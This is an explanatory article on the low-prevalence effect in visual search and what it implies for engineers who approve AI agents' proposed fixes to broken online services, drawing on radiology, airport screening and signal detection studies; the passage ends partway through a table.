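# The low-prevalence effect and missed errors when AI agents are usually right

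## What is the low-prevalence effect, and how could it affect approvals of AI fixes?

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Psychologists call the thing being searched for a target, such as a tumour in a scan or a knife in a suitcase, and its prevalence is the share of cases that contain one. Concern about the effect began in radiology, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), and experimenters have since found it in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards. A 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made it widely known. Participants missed 7% of targets when prevalence was 50% and 30% when it was 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the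 low prevalence effect*. Targets can be even rarer in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every 1,000 women who go for breast screening in North America are likely to have cancer.

Some software engineers now have a similar task. Companies use AI agents to work out why an online service has broken and propose a repair, and an engineer decides whether the repair goes ahead. If the agent is usually right, the engineer is looking for the rare proposal that would do harm.

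### From alert to repair

Engineers who run online services take turns being on call to respond when something breaks. An incident usually starts with an alert, such as one warning that a checkout page is keeping customers waiting too long. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides the response into stages. A person or program groups the related alerts and finds an owner for them, narrows down which component is at fault, explains how the failure happened, and then acts to restore the service. Afterwards, the team records what it learned.

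The worked example shows why the middle stages are hard. A new release of a payment service keeps objects in memory without limit. As memory fills, payments slow down, the checkout page retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Restarting the service shortens the waiting time for a while but leaves the fault in place, while going back to the previous release removes it. Both repairs look sensible to someone who sees only the alert.

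An AI agent can do much of this investigation. When an incident begins, the agent that AWS describes in *Working with DevOps Agent* examines metrics (measurements such as memory use), logs (programs' records of their own activity), traces of individual requests, code changes and release history. It then names a root cause and proposes a plan. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent that worked on 232 live incidents at one AWS team. It looked up the team's written procedures, searched the logs and posted its first comment after a median of 36 seconds. The eight engineers on the rota still made the decisions.

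The request an engineer sees before approving a fix can be brief. In an example from Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the company's agent reports that an application is slow because of high memory use, proposes restarting it, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows two buttons, Approve and Deny. Microsoft recommends requiring this approval for incidents in production, meaning on the systems that customers use. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, a ready-made set of permissions created in June 2026, similarly lets its agent change a customer's systems once an operator approves. From here on, "remediation proposal" means the agent's diagnosis together with the fix it asks permission to carry out, and "approver" means the on-call engineer who accepts or rejects it.

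Microsoft also suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then letting it act alone on the patterns "you're always approving". An unbroken run of approvals can mean that the agent made no errors or that the approver stopped checking, so this advice depends on the approver's judgement. Even an approver who catches every error could see a run of sound proposals by chance. If one proposal in 50 of some type is faulty, the chance that 50 in a row are all sound is about 36%.

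### A queue of 1,000 proposals

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 proposed fixes and 20 are wrong, so the prevalence of wrong fixes is 2%. These figures are invented for illustration.

One of the 20 concerns a database. Many services keep a primary copy of their data, which accepts new entries, and a replica, which receives each change slightly later. If the primary fails, engineers can promote the replica to replace it, which is called failover. Google Cloud's *Promote replicas for regional migration or disaster recovery* warns that recent transactions may never have reached the replica, and tells engineers to check the replication lag first, which is the number of seconds the replica is behind the primary.

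In the example, an online shop's database stops answering. The agent correctly concludes that the primary has failed and asks to promote the replica. This would usually be the right repair, but tonight the replica is 90 seconds behind, so at ten orders a second an approval would lose 900 orders. The proposal is worded just like the ones for sound failovers that the approver has accepted before. The only sign of trouble is a number on a monitoring page that the approver has to go and look for.

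GitHub, which hosts software code, had a similar experience in October 2018, though no AI agent was involved and nobody was asked to approve anything. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) recounts that maintenance work cut a network link for 43 seconds, and the failover software, behaving as configured, moved the primary databases from the East Coast of the United States to the West Coast. The East Coast copies still held a few seconds of writes that had not reached the West Coast, including 954 in one busy group of databases. The West Coast copies then took in nearly 40 minutes of new data, so neither side was complete and engineers could not safely switch back. They restored from backups instead. Service stayed degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, although GitHub reported that no user data was lost in the end.

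An approver's decision on a proposal has four possible outcomes, each with a name in signal detection theory, the standard framework for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty. The table assumes that the approver misses 40% of faulty proposals and wrongly rejects about 1% of sound ones.

| | Faulty proposals (20) | Sound proposals (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Approver rejects | Hit: 12 | False alarm: 10 |
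| Approver approves | Miss: 8 | Correct rejection: 970 |

The names for these outcomes are confusing because they don't match the button labels. The target is the faulty proposal, so clicking Deny on the proposal involving the lagging replica is a hit and clicking Approve is a miss. Approving a sound proposal is called a "correct rejection" because the approver has rejected the idea that a fault is present.

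The miss rate is the share of targets that get through, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. That is high, but it has been seen in laboratory studies. Untrained observers can miss that many or more when targets appear at 10% prevalence or below, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. We don't yet know whether engineers would do as badly, and the table does not depend on it.

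Overall accuracy doesn't show how many harmful changes an approver misses. The approver in the table makes the right decision 982 times out of 1,000, and someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 980 times. A team that tracked only accuracy would have trouble telling the two apart, even though the first stopped 12 harmful changes.

### Miss rate and escaped faults

How much harm reaches the service depends on both the reviewer's miss rate and how many faulty proposals arrive. Escaped faults are the faulty proposals that the reviewer approves. Their share of all proposals equals prevalence multiplied by the miss rate.

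Suppose an AI agent is wrong 20% of the time, and its approver, who sees faults often, misses 10% of them. A better agent is wrong 2% of the time, but its approver misses 40% of the faults.

| Per 1,000 proposals | Weaker agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals | 200 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Faults caught | 180 | 12 |
| Escaped faults | 20 (2%) | 8 (0.8%) |

So a better agent can cause the reviewer to miss a larger share of faults and still reduce the number that get through. With these numbers, even a reviewer who approved every one of the better agent's proposals would let 20 faults through, the same number that escape the careful reviewer of the weaker agent.

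Escaped faults fell in that example because faults became ten times rarer while the miss rate rose only fourfold. A smaller improvement in the agent could make the service worse. If the agent's error rate falls from 4% to 2% but the miss rate rises from 15% to 40%, escaped faults rise from 6 to 8 per 1,000. The count also treats all faults alike, but eight failovers that lose customer orders could easily cost more than 20 needless restarts.

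A miss rate can also rise when people check sensibly, so it doesn't prove carelessness. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker who knows how often the AI errs and weighs minutes of checking against the cost of an undetected mistake. Until errors become too rare to be worth checking for, a better AI makes this worker faster but doesn't change the share of all drafts that go through with errors. With Lijo's illustrative costs, that share is about 0.85%. If those costs held in the approval queue, the ideal worker would miss about 4% of the faults from an agent that is wrong 20% of the time, and about 42% from one that is wrong 2% of the time. An on-call approver seldom knows the agent's true error rate, so the model is a benchmark for judging real behaviour but doesn't justify it.

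### Telling faults apart, and being willing to say so

Two approvers can have the same miss rate for different reasons. One may have low sensitivity and be unable to tell a dangerous failover from a safe one. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer distinguishes targets from harmless cases, regardless of how readily they object. Knowing the database well and seeing the replication lag beside the proposal should both improve it.

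The other approver may see the difference well enough but want a lot of evidence before clicking Deny. Psychologists call the amount of evidence a person requires the criterion. If both engineers read the same lag of 20 seconds, one with a low criterion rejects the failover and asks questions, while one with a high criterion reasons that replicas are always a little behind and approves it. Raising the criterion produces more misses and fewer false alarms.

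A low miss rate therefore means little unless the false alarms are also known. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that if false alarms were not penalized, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. In the example queue, that policy would catch all 20 faults but also block 980 sound repairs, many of them while customers waited for the service to return.

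Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 29 publications and found that in visual search, people use a stricter criterion when targets are rare, meaning they demand more evidence before reporting one. There was no consistent change in how well they could tell targets from other things. If approvers behave the same way, teaching database theory may do little to help an engineer who can already recognize a lagging replica. An engineer who never opens the monitoring page has a different problem, because they have no evidence to weigh.

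### From images to proposals

All of this assumes that an engineer reading a proposal resembles a person searching a picture. One similarity is that a remediation proposal, like a radiologist's scan, stays in view until the reader moves on. Older research on watchkeeping used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, but an approver who misses a fault doesn't miss it because it disappeared too quickly.

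The comparison with radiology is weaker in other ways. A radiologist examines the evidence itself and, when reading unaided, starts with no verdict. An approver starts with the agent's summary of evidence that lies elsewhere and a recommendation to act, often while the service is down. Feedback also differs. Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which rare mismatches led to more misses only when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Approvers get this feedback inconsistently. They may learn of lost orders within the hour, but a restart that hides a memory fault can look like a success for days, and an engineer who rejects a sound repair may never find out.

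There is little direct evidence on workflows in which an AI agent prepares a specific change and a human authorises it. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 operations systems built on language models and sorted them by what each one did in its evaluation without a new human decision. Fourteen gave advice, six investigated without changing anything, and two acted on their own within fixed limits. None was evaluated preparing a specific change for a human to authorise. Evidence on whether the low-prevalence effect carries over from images to proposed changes therefore has to come partly from studies of people who work with automated aids or check other kinds of AI output.

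If the effect does carry over, it may also be hard to reduce there. Becker and colleagues describe it as stubborn in the laboratory, where many attempts to remove it have failed. In an approval queue, any remedy that works by making engineers readier to click Deny will also block some sound repairs, and each blocked repair prolongs an outage.

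## How much more often are rare targets missed?

In the 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, misses rose from 7% to 30% when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. Participants looked for a tool in a cluttered picture. The objects overlapped and some were hard to make out, as in an X-ray of a suitcase.

The participants had no expertise in screening, which had a practical advantage. As Wolfe explains in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, the team could collect 2,000 trials at low prevalence and a few hundred at high prevalence, more than anyone could ask of a radiologist. Even 2,000 trials yield few targets, though. At 1% prevalence they contain 20, so one more miss raises the miss rate in such a run by five percentage points. (Wolfe's review gives the low prevalence as 2%, which would double the number of targets.)

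Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got nearly the same result two years later. They showed 20 young adults sets of 3 to 18 photographed objects, such as toys, birds and clothes, and asked them to look for a tool. There was no time limit. Half of the participants could go back and correct an answer. These are the results for the ten who could not:

| Prevalence | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
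|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The last two columns are calculated from the error rates with the usual formulas. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. Then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), and c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. At 50% prevalence the hit rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 0.7%, so d′ = 1.28 + 2.46 = 3.74 and c = −½ × (1.28 − 2.46) = 0.59.

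By this calculation, people could tell tools from other objects equally well at every prevalence, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a tool when tools were rarer. The three values of d′ match more closely than the data can justify, since the false alarm rates are based on only about 17 false alarms in all. But later experiments typically found the same pattern.

### Screeners and radiologists

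Researchers have found the same pattern in professionals, who have more practice and more at stake than volunteers looking for hammers. Wolfe and other colleagues found it in newly trained airport screeners in 2013. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also reports it in cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer.

Testing professionals during their everyday work is harder. Researchers can't fill a hospital's screening list with cancers, and they can't ask radiologists to read thousands of healthy scans in a laboratory. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) instead added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital over nine months. Fifty showed cancer, and 50 came from women who showed no sign of it for at least two more years. Each case went to one radiologist. The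 extra cancers raised prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part in the study, but none reported recognizing an inserted case.

Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 readers read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. This time, half the cases contained cancer, and the readers knew they were in an experiment.

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic and an average of 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and the other eight were each found by at least one. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic than in the laboratory (20% compared with 27%), though that difference could be chance.

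Evans and colleagues deliberately included cases of varying difficulty. Some were mammograms taken a year or two before anyone diagnosed the cancer, which the original reader had passed as normal. The 30% is therefore not an estimate of how many cancers radiologists miss in general. Comparing it with the 12% is more informative because the cases were the same both times.

The two settings also differed in ways other than prevalence, however. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is waiting. That is reasonable, but it leaves out the consequences of a false alarm. Flagging a healthy mammogram in the laboratory doesn't send anybody for a needless biopsy, so readers might flag more cases there even if cancer were just as rare as in the clinic.

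Something besides the criterion may also have changed. If the radiologists had only become stricter, then by the formulas above, false alarms would have fallen from 27% to about 10% as misses rose from 12% to 30%. False alarms fell only to 20%. Perhaps the radiologists were also somewhat worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue amid the demands of a working clinic. This is weak evidence, though, because with 50 healthy cases the difference between 10% and 20% is only five reports.

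An on-call approver works in conditions closer to those of the clinic than the laboratory. The approver is doing a real job, knows that faults are rare, and has to answer for a false alarm if it prolongs an outage. The study can't separate the effects of these conditions, but they would also occur together in an approval queue.

### Items that almost never appear

Some targets appear in far fewer than 1% of cases, and studying them in a laboratory would take an enormous number of trials. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) instead used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden objects in simulated X-rays of bags.

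*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden object. Thirty of these each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players missed them 73% of the time. They missed only 8% of the objects that appeared more than 1% of the time.

Here the rare thing is a particular kind of target, whereas Wolfe's 1% was the share of pictures that contained any target. The difference matters in medicine. About 0.5% of screening mammograms contain cancer, but fewer than 0.05% contain architectural distortion, one specific sign of it, according to Mitroff and Biggs. It would also matter in an approval queue. In the invented queue of 1,000 proposals, 20 were faulty, but only one involved a lagging replica. An approver who has learned to expect a fault in one proposal out of 50 could still be badly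 prepared for the lagging replica.

The game can't show how much of the 73% is due to rarity alone, because it compares different objects with each other. A rare object might also be harder to see. Players have also had less practice with it, and may not know what a stick of dynamite looks like on an X-ray. An experimenter can avoid this problem by making the same object common for some people and rare for others.

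The same caution applies even more strongly to undercover tests at real airports, in which officials try to carry forbidden items through a checkpoint. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of 95% for baggage screeners, apparently from such tests. We can't tell how much of that rate is due to low prevalence, because nobody ran the same tests at a checkpoint where weapons were common.

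Screeners have plenty of other reasons to miss things. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, describe several of them:

- Screeners often have only about six seconds for a bag, with a queue of anxious passengers behind it.
- Objects in an X-ray overlap and show through one another. Where a metal object lies over an organic one, the machine may average the two and give the overlap a colour that suggests neither.
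- Screeners look for several kinds of threat at once. Explosives usually appear orange and metal weapons blue or black, and people who search for two colours waste more glances on objects of neither colour.

Undercover testers can also choose what to hide and how to hide it. Rarity may well help them succeed, but the test results alone can't show how much.

### Pooling the experiments

The most complete estimate of the effect comes from the July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues. It includes 62 comparisons from 29 publications, drawn from experiments in which people searched for targets at both low (1% to 30%) and medium (40% to 60%) prevalence. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%.

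The average change in criterion was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The statistic g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, so 1.8 is very large.

A negative g means that people's criterion was higher when targets were rare, so they demanded more evidence before reporting one. It is negative because Caruso and colleagues subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence value. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, for example, the criterion was about 0.6 at 50% prevalence and 1.4 at 2%, a difference of −0.8. If the standard deviation were 0.44, dividing by it would give a g of about −1.8.

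The average effect on sensitivity was g = 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37. This average would mean slightly better discrimination at medium prevalence, but the interval includes zero.

These numbers can't be converted directly into miss rates, because the same change in criterion causes many misses in a hard task and few in an easy one. As a rough guide, Caruso and colleagues note that lowering prevalence alone has raised misses from around 10% to 30% or 40% in a range of tasks.

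Results also vary widely around the average. The meta-analysis's prediction interval for the criterion, which estimates where the result of a new experiment would fall, runs from −3.50 to −0.10. A new task, such as an approval queue, would probably show some shift in the expected direction, but the shift could be anywhere from barely noticeable to enormous.

#### What makes the shift larger

Caruso and colleagues then tested whether features of the experiments could account for the variation, and found two that did. The shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right than when they got no feedback. It was also about 0.05 standard deviations larger for each additional percentage point of difference between the two prevalences.

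Both findings come from a set of 24 statistical tests. Even if there were no real effects, about one test in 20 would look significant, so one of the two findings could be a fluke. On these numbers alone, the feedback result is weaker, because its confidence interval (−1.86 to −0.08) almost includes zero. But individual experiments that compared searching with and without feedback have found the same thing, which makes it more believable.

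Summaries given after a whole block of trials made no clear difference, but all six estimates for them came from one publication. The effect also did not differ reliably between novices and professionals, or between medical images, baggage and other pictures. This agrees with the results from screeners and mammographers, and gives no reason to expect an experienced engineer to be immune.

The finding about prevalence gaps is hard to reconcile with the airport game. In the meta-analysis, the relationship between the prevalence gap and the shift in criterion looked roughly linear. In the airport game, Mitroff and Biggs found a logarithmic relationship, in which detection falls by about the same amount with each tenfold drop in target frequency. Suppose an AI agent improves from one fault in 50 proposals to one in 500. The gap from a 50% baseline widens by only 1.8 percentage points, so the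 approver's criterion would hardly move if the relationship is linear. If it is logarithmic, misses would rise substantially.

One analysis measures overall prevalence and the other measures the frequency of single items, so both could be right. But the meta-analysis included no prevalence below 1%, and a straight line fitted mostly to prevalences between 2% and 5% is unreliable at 0.2%. For a very reliable agent, the game's results may be the better guide, despite the game's flaws.

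#### How far to trust the average

An earlier meta-analysis by Todd Horowitz (2017) covered 37 effects from 13 publications and reached the same main conclusion, that rarity changes the criterion but not sensitivity. Horowitz also found that the effect was weaker in searches of simulated baggage and stronger in searches for simple shapes. Caruso and colleagues could not confirm either difference, though they had too few comparisons with shapes for a reliable test.

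The 2026 analysis suggests that differences in method may explain why its results disagree with Horowitz's. Several effects from one publication often share participants or procedures, so they shouldn't count as fully independent evidence. The 2026 analysis adjusts for this, but Horowitz's paper did not describe doing so. The two analyses also used different sets of studies, and Horowitz did not test feedback.

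The average of −1.80 is probably too large. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, as would be expected if small studies with unimpressive results were less likely to be published. Caruso and colleagues think genuine differences between experiments are a likelier explanation, which could be true. They also identified roughly 140 effects that met their criteria but could analyse fewer than half, because the publications did not report enough data. The direction of the effect is not in much doubt, but the most precise studies found the smallest shifts, and those are a safer starting point for estimating the shift in a new task.

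### Moving scenes, faces and emails

Road hazards don't stay in view the way a bag or a mammogram stays on the screen while someone examines it. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard that would require a driver to respond, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car braking suddenly. Half the clips contained a hazard in one session, and only 4% did in another. The 16 participants' miss rate was more than twice as high in the 4% session.

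In a further experiment, participants missed hazards even more often at a hazard rate of 1% than at 10%. Telling participants about the low-prevalence effect beforehand did not protect them from it.

These results suggest that the effect is not just a quirk of searching still pictures for objects. Participants had to judge whether a situation was dangerous instead of looking for shapes from a list. That is a little closer to what an approver does, though an approver has much longer than a third of a second.

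In simulated video surveillance, participants who watched several camera feeds missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), a trade-press report. This result may not apply as well to reviewing an AI agent's proposals, because the threats passed out of view, while a proposal remains available until someone answers it.

The face-matching experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite found the low-prevalence effect in a comparison task when participants received feedback. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar person, much as an official compares a traveller with a passport, so they did not have to search a cluttered scene. The experimenters attributed the effect to participants learning from the feedback how rare mismatches were.

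Emails are even more like a remediation proposal because people have to read them. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock gave participants 300 messages to handle in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, depending on the group, and were most likely to succeed in the 1% group. Sawyer and Hancock called this a prevalence paradox, in which a filter that removes most of the malicious emails can leave people worse at catching the rest.

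The resemblance to a remediation proposal is limited because a suspicious email often contains the evidence against it, such as an odd address or an unexpected attachment, while the replica's lag appears only on a separate monitoring page. The experiments on roads, faces and emails don't test whether people look for evidence that isn't in front of them.

### When the effect shrinks or disappears

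The ten people in Fleck and Mitroff's other group could press a key to reverse their previous answer. In their first answers, they missed 8%, 19% and 27% of targets as targets became rarer. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the remaining differences were no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but pressed the wrong key out of haste.

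That conclusion was too sweeping. A rise from 4% to 10% is still more than a doubling, and a test on ten people could easily fail to detect it. In 2009 Wolfe, Horowitz and Michael Van Wert reported that searchers frequently missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves. Kosovicheva and colleagues also let participants change their answers about road hazards, and the effect persisted. Slips of the finger probably cause some misses in fast, repetitive searches, but they would cause fewer in an approval queue, where decisions come less often and take longer.

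Fleck and Mitroff also used pace to argue that radiologists might escape the effect. A radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and reads fewer than 100 images a day. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's study made 1,400 decisions in about 80 minutes, averaging under three seconds per response. Fleck and Mitroff also cited a 2003 study by David Gur and colleagues, which found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease.

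But Gur's team measured the area under the ROC curve, which can't detect a change in criterion. This area is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen diseased case more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Readers can rank cases equally well at any prevalence and still miss more disease when it is rare, if they adopt a stricter criterion and require more suspicion before reporting anything. Evans and colleagues note that when Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, readers' confidence ratings changed with prevalence in a way that would fit a stricter criterion. So the study is good evidence that radiologists distinguish diseased from healthy cases equally well at any prevalence, but it doesn't show that they avoid extra misses when disease is rare.

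Experiments without feedback are a more serious exception. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found the effect in 106 people who received feedback but no reliable change in misses among 98 who did not. Kosovicheva and colleagues likewise found that the effect for road hazards depended on feedback after each clip. In another experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, novices and experts looked for cancerous cells among healthy ones. At low prevalence, both groups reliably became stricter about calling a cell cancerous only when they received feedback.

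Feedback can't be essential in every task, though, because misses still tripled when Fleck and Mitroff gave none. They told participants before each set of trials whether prevalence would be high, medium or low, so people may have adjusted to what they were told. But Kosovicheva and colleagues also told participants that hazards would be rare, and that wasn't enough to produce the effect. It may matter that a hammer is clearly a tool, while people can disagree about whether a road situation is hazardous.

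When a target is vaguely defined, rarity can have the opposite effect. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues asked people to sort coloured dots into blue and purple, without feedback. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call some dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. This effect, which the researchers named prevalence-induced concept change, lowers the criterion for calling something a target, so people miss fewer targets and raise more false alarms.

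Approvers could plausibly become either less or more willing to flag a proposal. They learn from experience that the agent is usually right, which should make them demand stronger evidence before calling something a fault. But their feedback is patchy, and "risky" is a much vaguer category than "tool", so an engineer who hasn't seen a dangerous proposal for weeks might instead start rejecting ones that used to seem acceptable. A team could tell which is happening only by tracking false alarms as well as misses.

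## Why do people miss more when targets are rare?

Psychologists have four main explanations for the low-prevalence effect, and more than one could be right. Jeremy Wolfe and Michael Van Wert combined two of them in an influential 2010 account, proposing that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before calling anything a target. Other researchers have proposed that people look in less useful places or press the "nothing there" key out of habit.

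Each of these would look different in an approval queue. In the failover example, the only sign of trouble was a 90-second replication lag shown on a separate monitoring page.

| Explanation | In a picture search | In the failover example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quitting threshold | Gives up before reaching the target | Approves without opening any monitoring page |
| Weaker guidance of attention | Looks at the wrong objects | Checks the error log but not the lag |
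| Stricter criterion | Looks at the target and decides it is harmless | Reads "90 seconds" and accepts it |
| Habitual keypress | Recognizes the target but presses the wrong key | Notices the lag just after clicking Approve |

### Did the searcher look at the target?

Researchers can tell some of these apart by recording where people look. A miss is a search error if the person's gaze never landed on the target, and an identification error if they looked straight at it and still answered that nothing was there. According to *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments*, the distinction comes from radiology, where researchers found that readers had looked at a substantial proportion of tumours and still missed them.

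Rarity seems to increase both search errors and identification errors. Peltier and Becker (2016) tracked people's eyes at high, medium and low prevalence, and found that identification errors became more common as prevalence fell, though search errors still made up most of the misses. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) report that at 10% prevalence, people had never looked at 76% of the targets they missed.

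In the 2026 study of probe trials by Becker and colleagues, errors were split more evenly between targets people never looked at and targets they looked at but still missed. Thirty-two students searched 24 shapes for a T or an O, and each letter appeared in 10% of displays. Without probes, the students missed 32% of the targets, and they had never looked at slightly more than half of those.

In *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) report that people in their earlier work missed rare targets mainly because they looked at them without recognizing them. In the 2015 experiment, 16 people searched for a T of a known colour among coloured shapes. Rarity had no detectable effect on how soon they first looked at the T, but it made them less likely to report it after looking at it.

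A likely reason for the disagreement is that some targets are easier to find than others. Godwin's participants could use colour to find the T, and typically made only about three fixations when it was present, which left little opportunity to give up too early. In the 2026 experiment, everything was black, and people looked at about 16 of the 24 shapes before deciding that there was no target.

If this is right, the kinds of errors approvers make would depend on where the evidence appears. An approver who has to open another page to see the replication lag could easily approve without looking at it. If the lag appeared beside the Approve button, more of the remaining misses would come from approvers who read the number and accepted it.

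### Stopping sooner

People tend to answer faster when targets are rare. In the 2024 experiments by Becker and colleagues, people took an average of 4.2 seconds to decide that a still display contained no target when prevalence was 40%, and 3.9 seconds when it was 10%. Fleck and Mitroff found that, within their low-prevalence trials, the answers leading up to a miss were on average 231 milliseconds faster than those leading up to a hit.

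Wolfe and colleagues suggested in 2005 that people stop searching a little sooner after each correct "nothing there" answer. Mistakes have the opposite effect. Fleck and Mitroff's participants slowed down by 161 milliseconds after missing a target. When targets are rare, people have long runs of correct answers and few mistakes to slow them down.

Becker and colleagues tested whether the low-prevalence effect depends on people ending their search early. Some participants watched 24 shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a target. They had no "nothing there" key, so they couldn't move on early. Others searched still displays of the same shapes. Detection was lower for rare targets than for common ones, by roughly six percentage points in the moving version and four in the still version. The difference between these two drops was not statistically significant.

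These effects are small, so the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate difference between moving and still displays. People can also stop searching while they keep looking at the screen.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by early stopping. People searched for Ts and Ls at the same time. One letter appeared in 40% of displays and the other in 10%, so half of the displays contained a target. Giving up early should have affected both letters equally, yet people found the common letter in 41% of the displays that contained it and the rare letter in 37%.

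In the same way, an approver who rejects a needless restart every week could still miss the one failover that involves a lagging replica.

### Looking in the wrong places

People can't examine every object in a crowded scene, so they select the likely ones. In a model by Marvin Chun and Jeremy Wolfe, each object has an activation level based on how much it stands out and how closely it resembles the target. People examine only the objects above a certain level, called the activation threshold. Becker and colleagues suggest that this threshold rises when targets are rare. People would then examine fewer objects, even on a moving display where they can't end the search early.

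A 2026 eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues gives more direct evidence that frequency affects where people look. They added displays that contained one letter much more often than the other. On the ordinary displays, people then tended to look first at shapes resembling the more frequent letter, and this preference lasted for about 12 fixations. The share of targets people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, but the improvement was reliable only for the more frequent letter. People didn't examine more shapes in total or get better at recognizing a target after looking at it.

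People may also stop relying on a clue that rarely leads to a target. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used colour less to guide their search when many objects of the right colour were harmless. An approver who has checked the replication lag 200 times and always found it close to zero could stop checking it for the same reason.

People don't expect rare targets and have seen few of them recently. Godwin and colleagues separated these two influences by alternating between displays with a 95% chance of containing a target and displays with a 5% chance. In one condition the target was always the same colour, so participants saw it often but had little reason to expect it on the 5% displays. They were still less likely to recognize it on those displays, but the effect was about half as large as when the rare target had its own colour.

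So both expectation and recent experience seem to matter, although this was a small experiment with simple shapes. Both could make an approver more likely to miss a lagging replica, since lagging replicas are unlikely and the last one may have been months ago.

### Pressing the usual key

The evidence for hasty keypresses comes mainly from Fleck and Mitroff's experiment in which participants could correct their answers, where 94% of the corrections reversed a miss. Even participants who couldn't make corrections slowed down after missing a target, though nobody told them they had missed it, so they must have noticed at least some of the targets they failed to report.

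But habit doesn't explain the whole effect. Godwin and colleagues cite earlier experiments where the effect remained after researchers controlled for the habit of giving the same response. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) included searches in which images appeared in a rapid stream. People couldn't end these trials early by pressing a key, but they still missed rare targets more often.

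Approvers who click Approve by reflex could make a similar slip. Some wouldn't be able to correct it, because the failover may have begun before they think about the lag.

### Demanding more evidence

The remaining explanation is that people look at the target but want more evidence before they report it. Peltier and Becker found that as prevalence fell, people looked for longer at targets and more briefly at other objects. They explain this with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence about an object until the evidence reaches one of two limits, "target" or "not a target". If targets are rare, the person starts closer to "not a target". They then need little evidence to dismiss other objects, but they need more to report a real target and are more likely to dismiss it by mistake.

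Signal detection theory ignores time, but it can show how strict a reviewer should be. Suppose each proposal leaves the approver with some level of suspicion. Sound proposals average −d′/2 on this scale and faulty ones average +d′/2, and both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. The approver rejects every proposal whose level is above the criterion, c. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, then:

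hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The miss rate is 1 minus the hit rate. The best criterion is the one that minimizes the average cost of mistakes. At a suspicion level of x, the evidence is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a faulty proposal as from a sound one. The approver should reject the proposal when this ratio is greater than

β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

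where p is prevalence. The best criterion is the point where the two are equal, which gives c = ln β / d′.

Here are the results for an approver with a d′ of 2:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Best criterion | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 0 | 16% | 16% |
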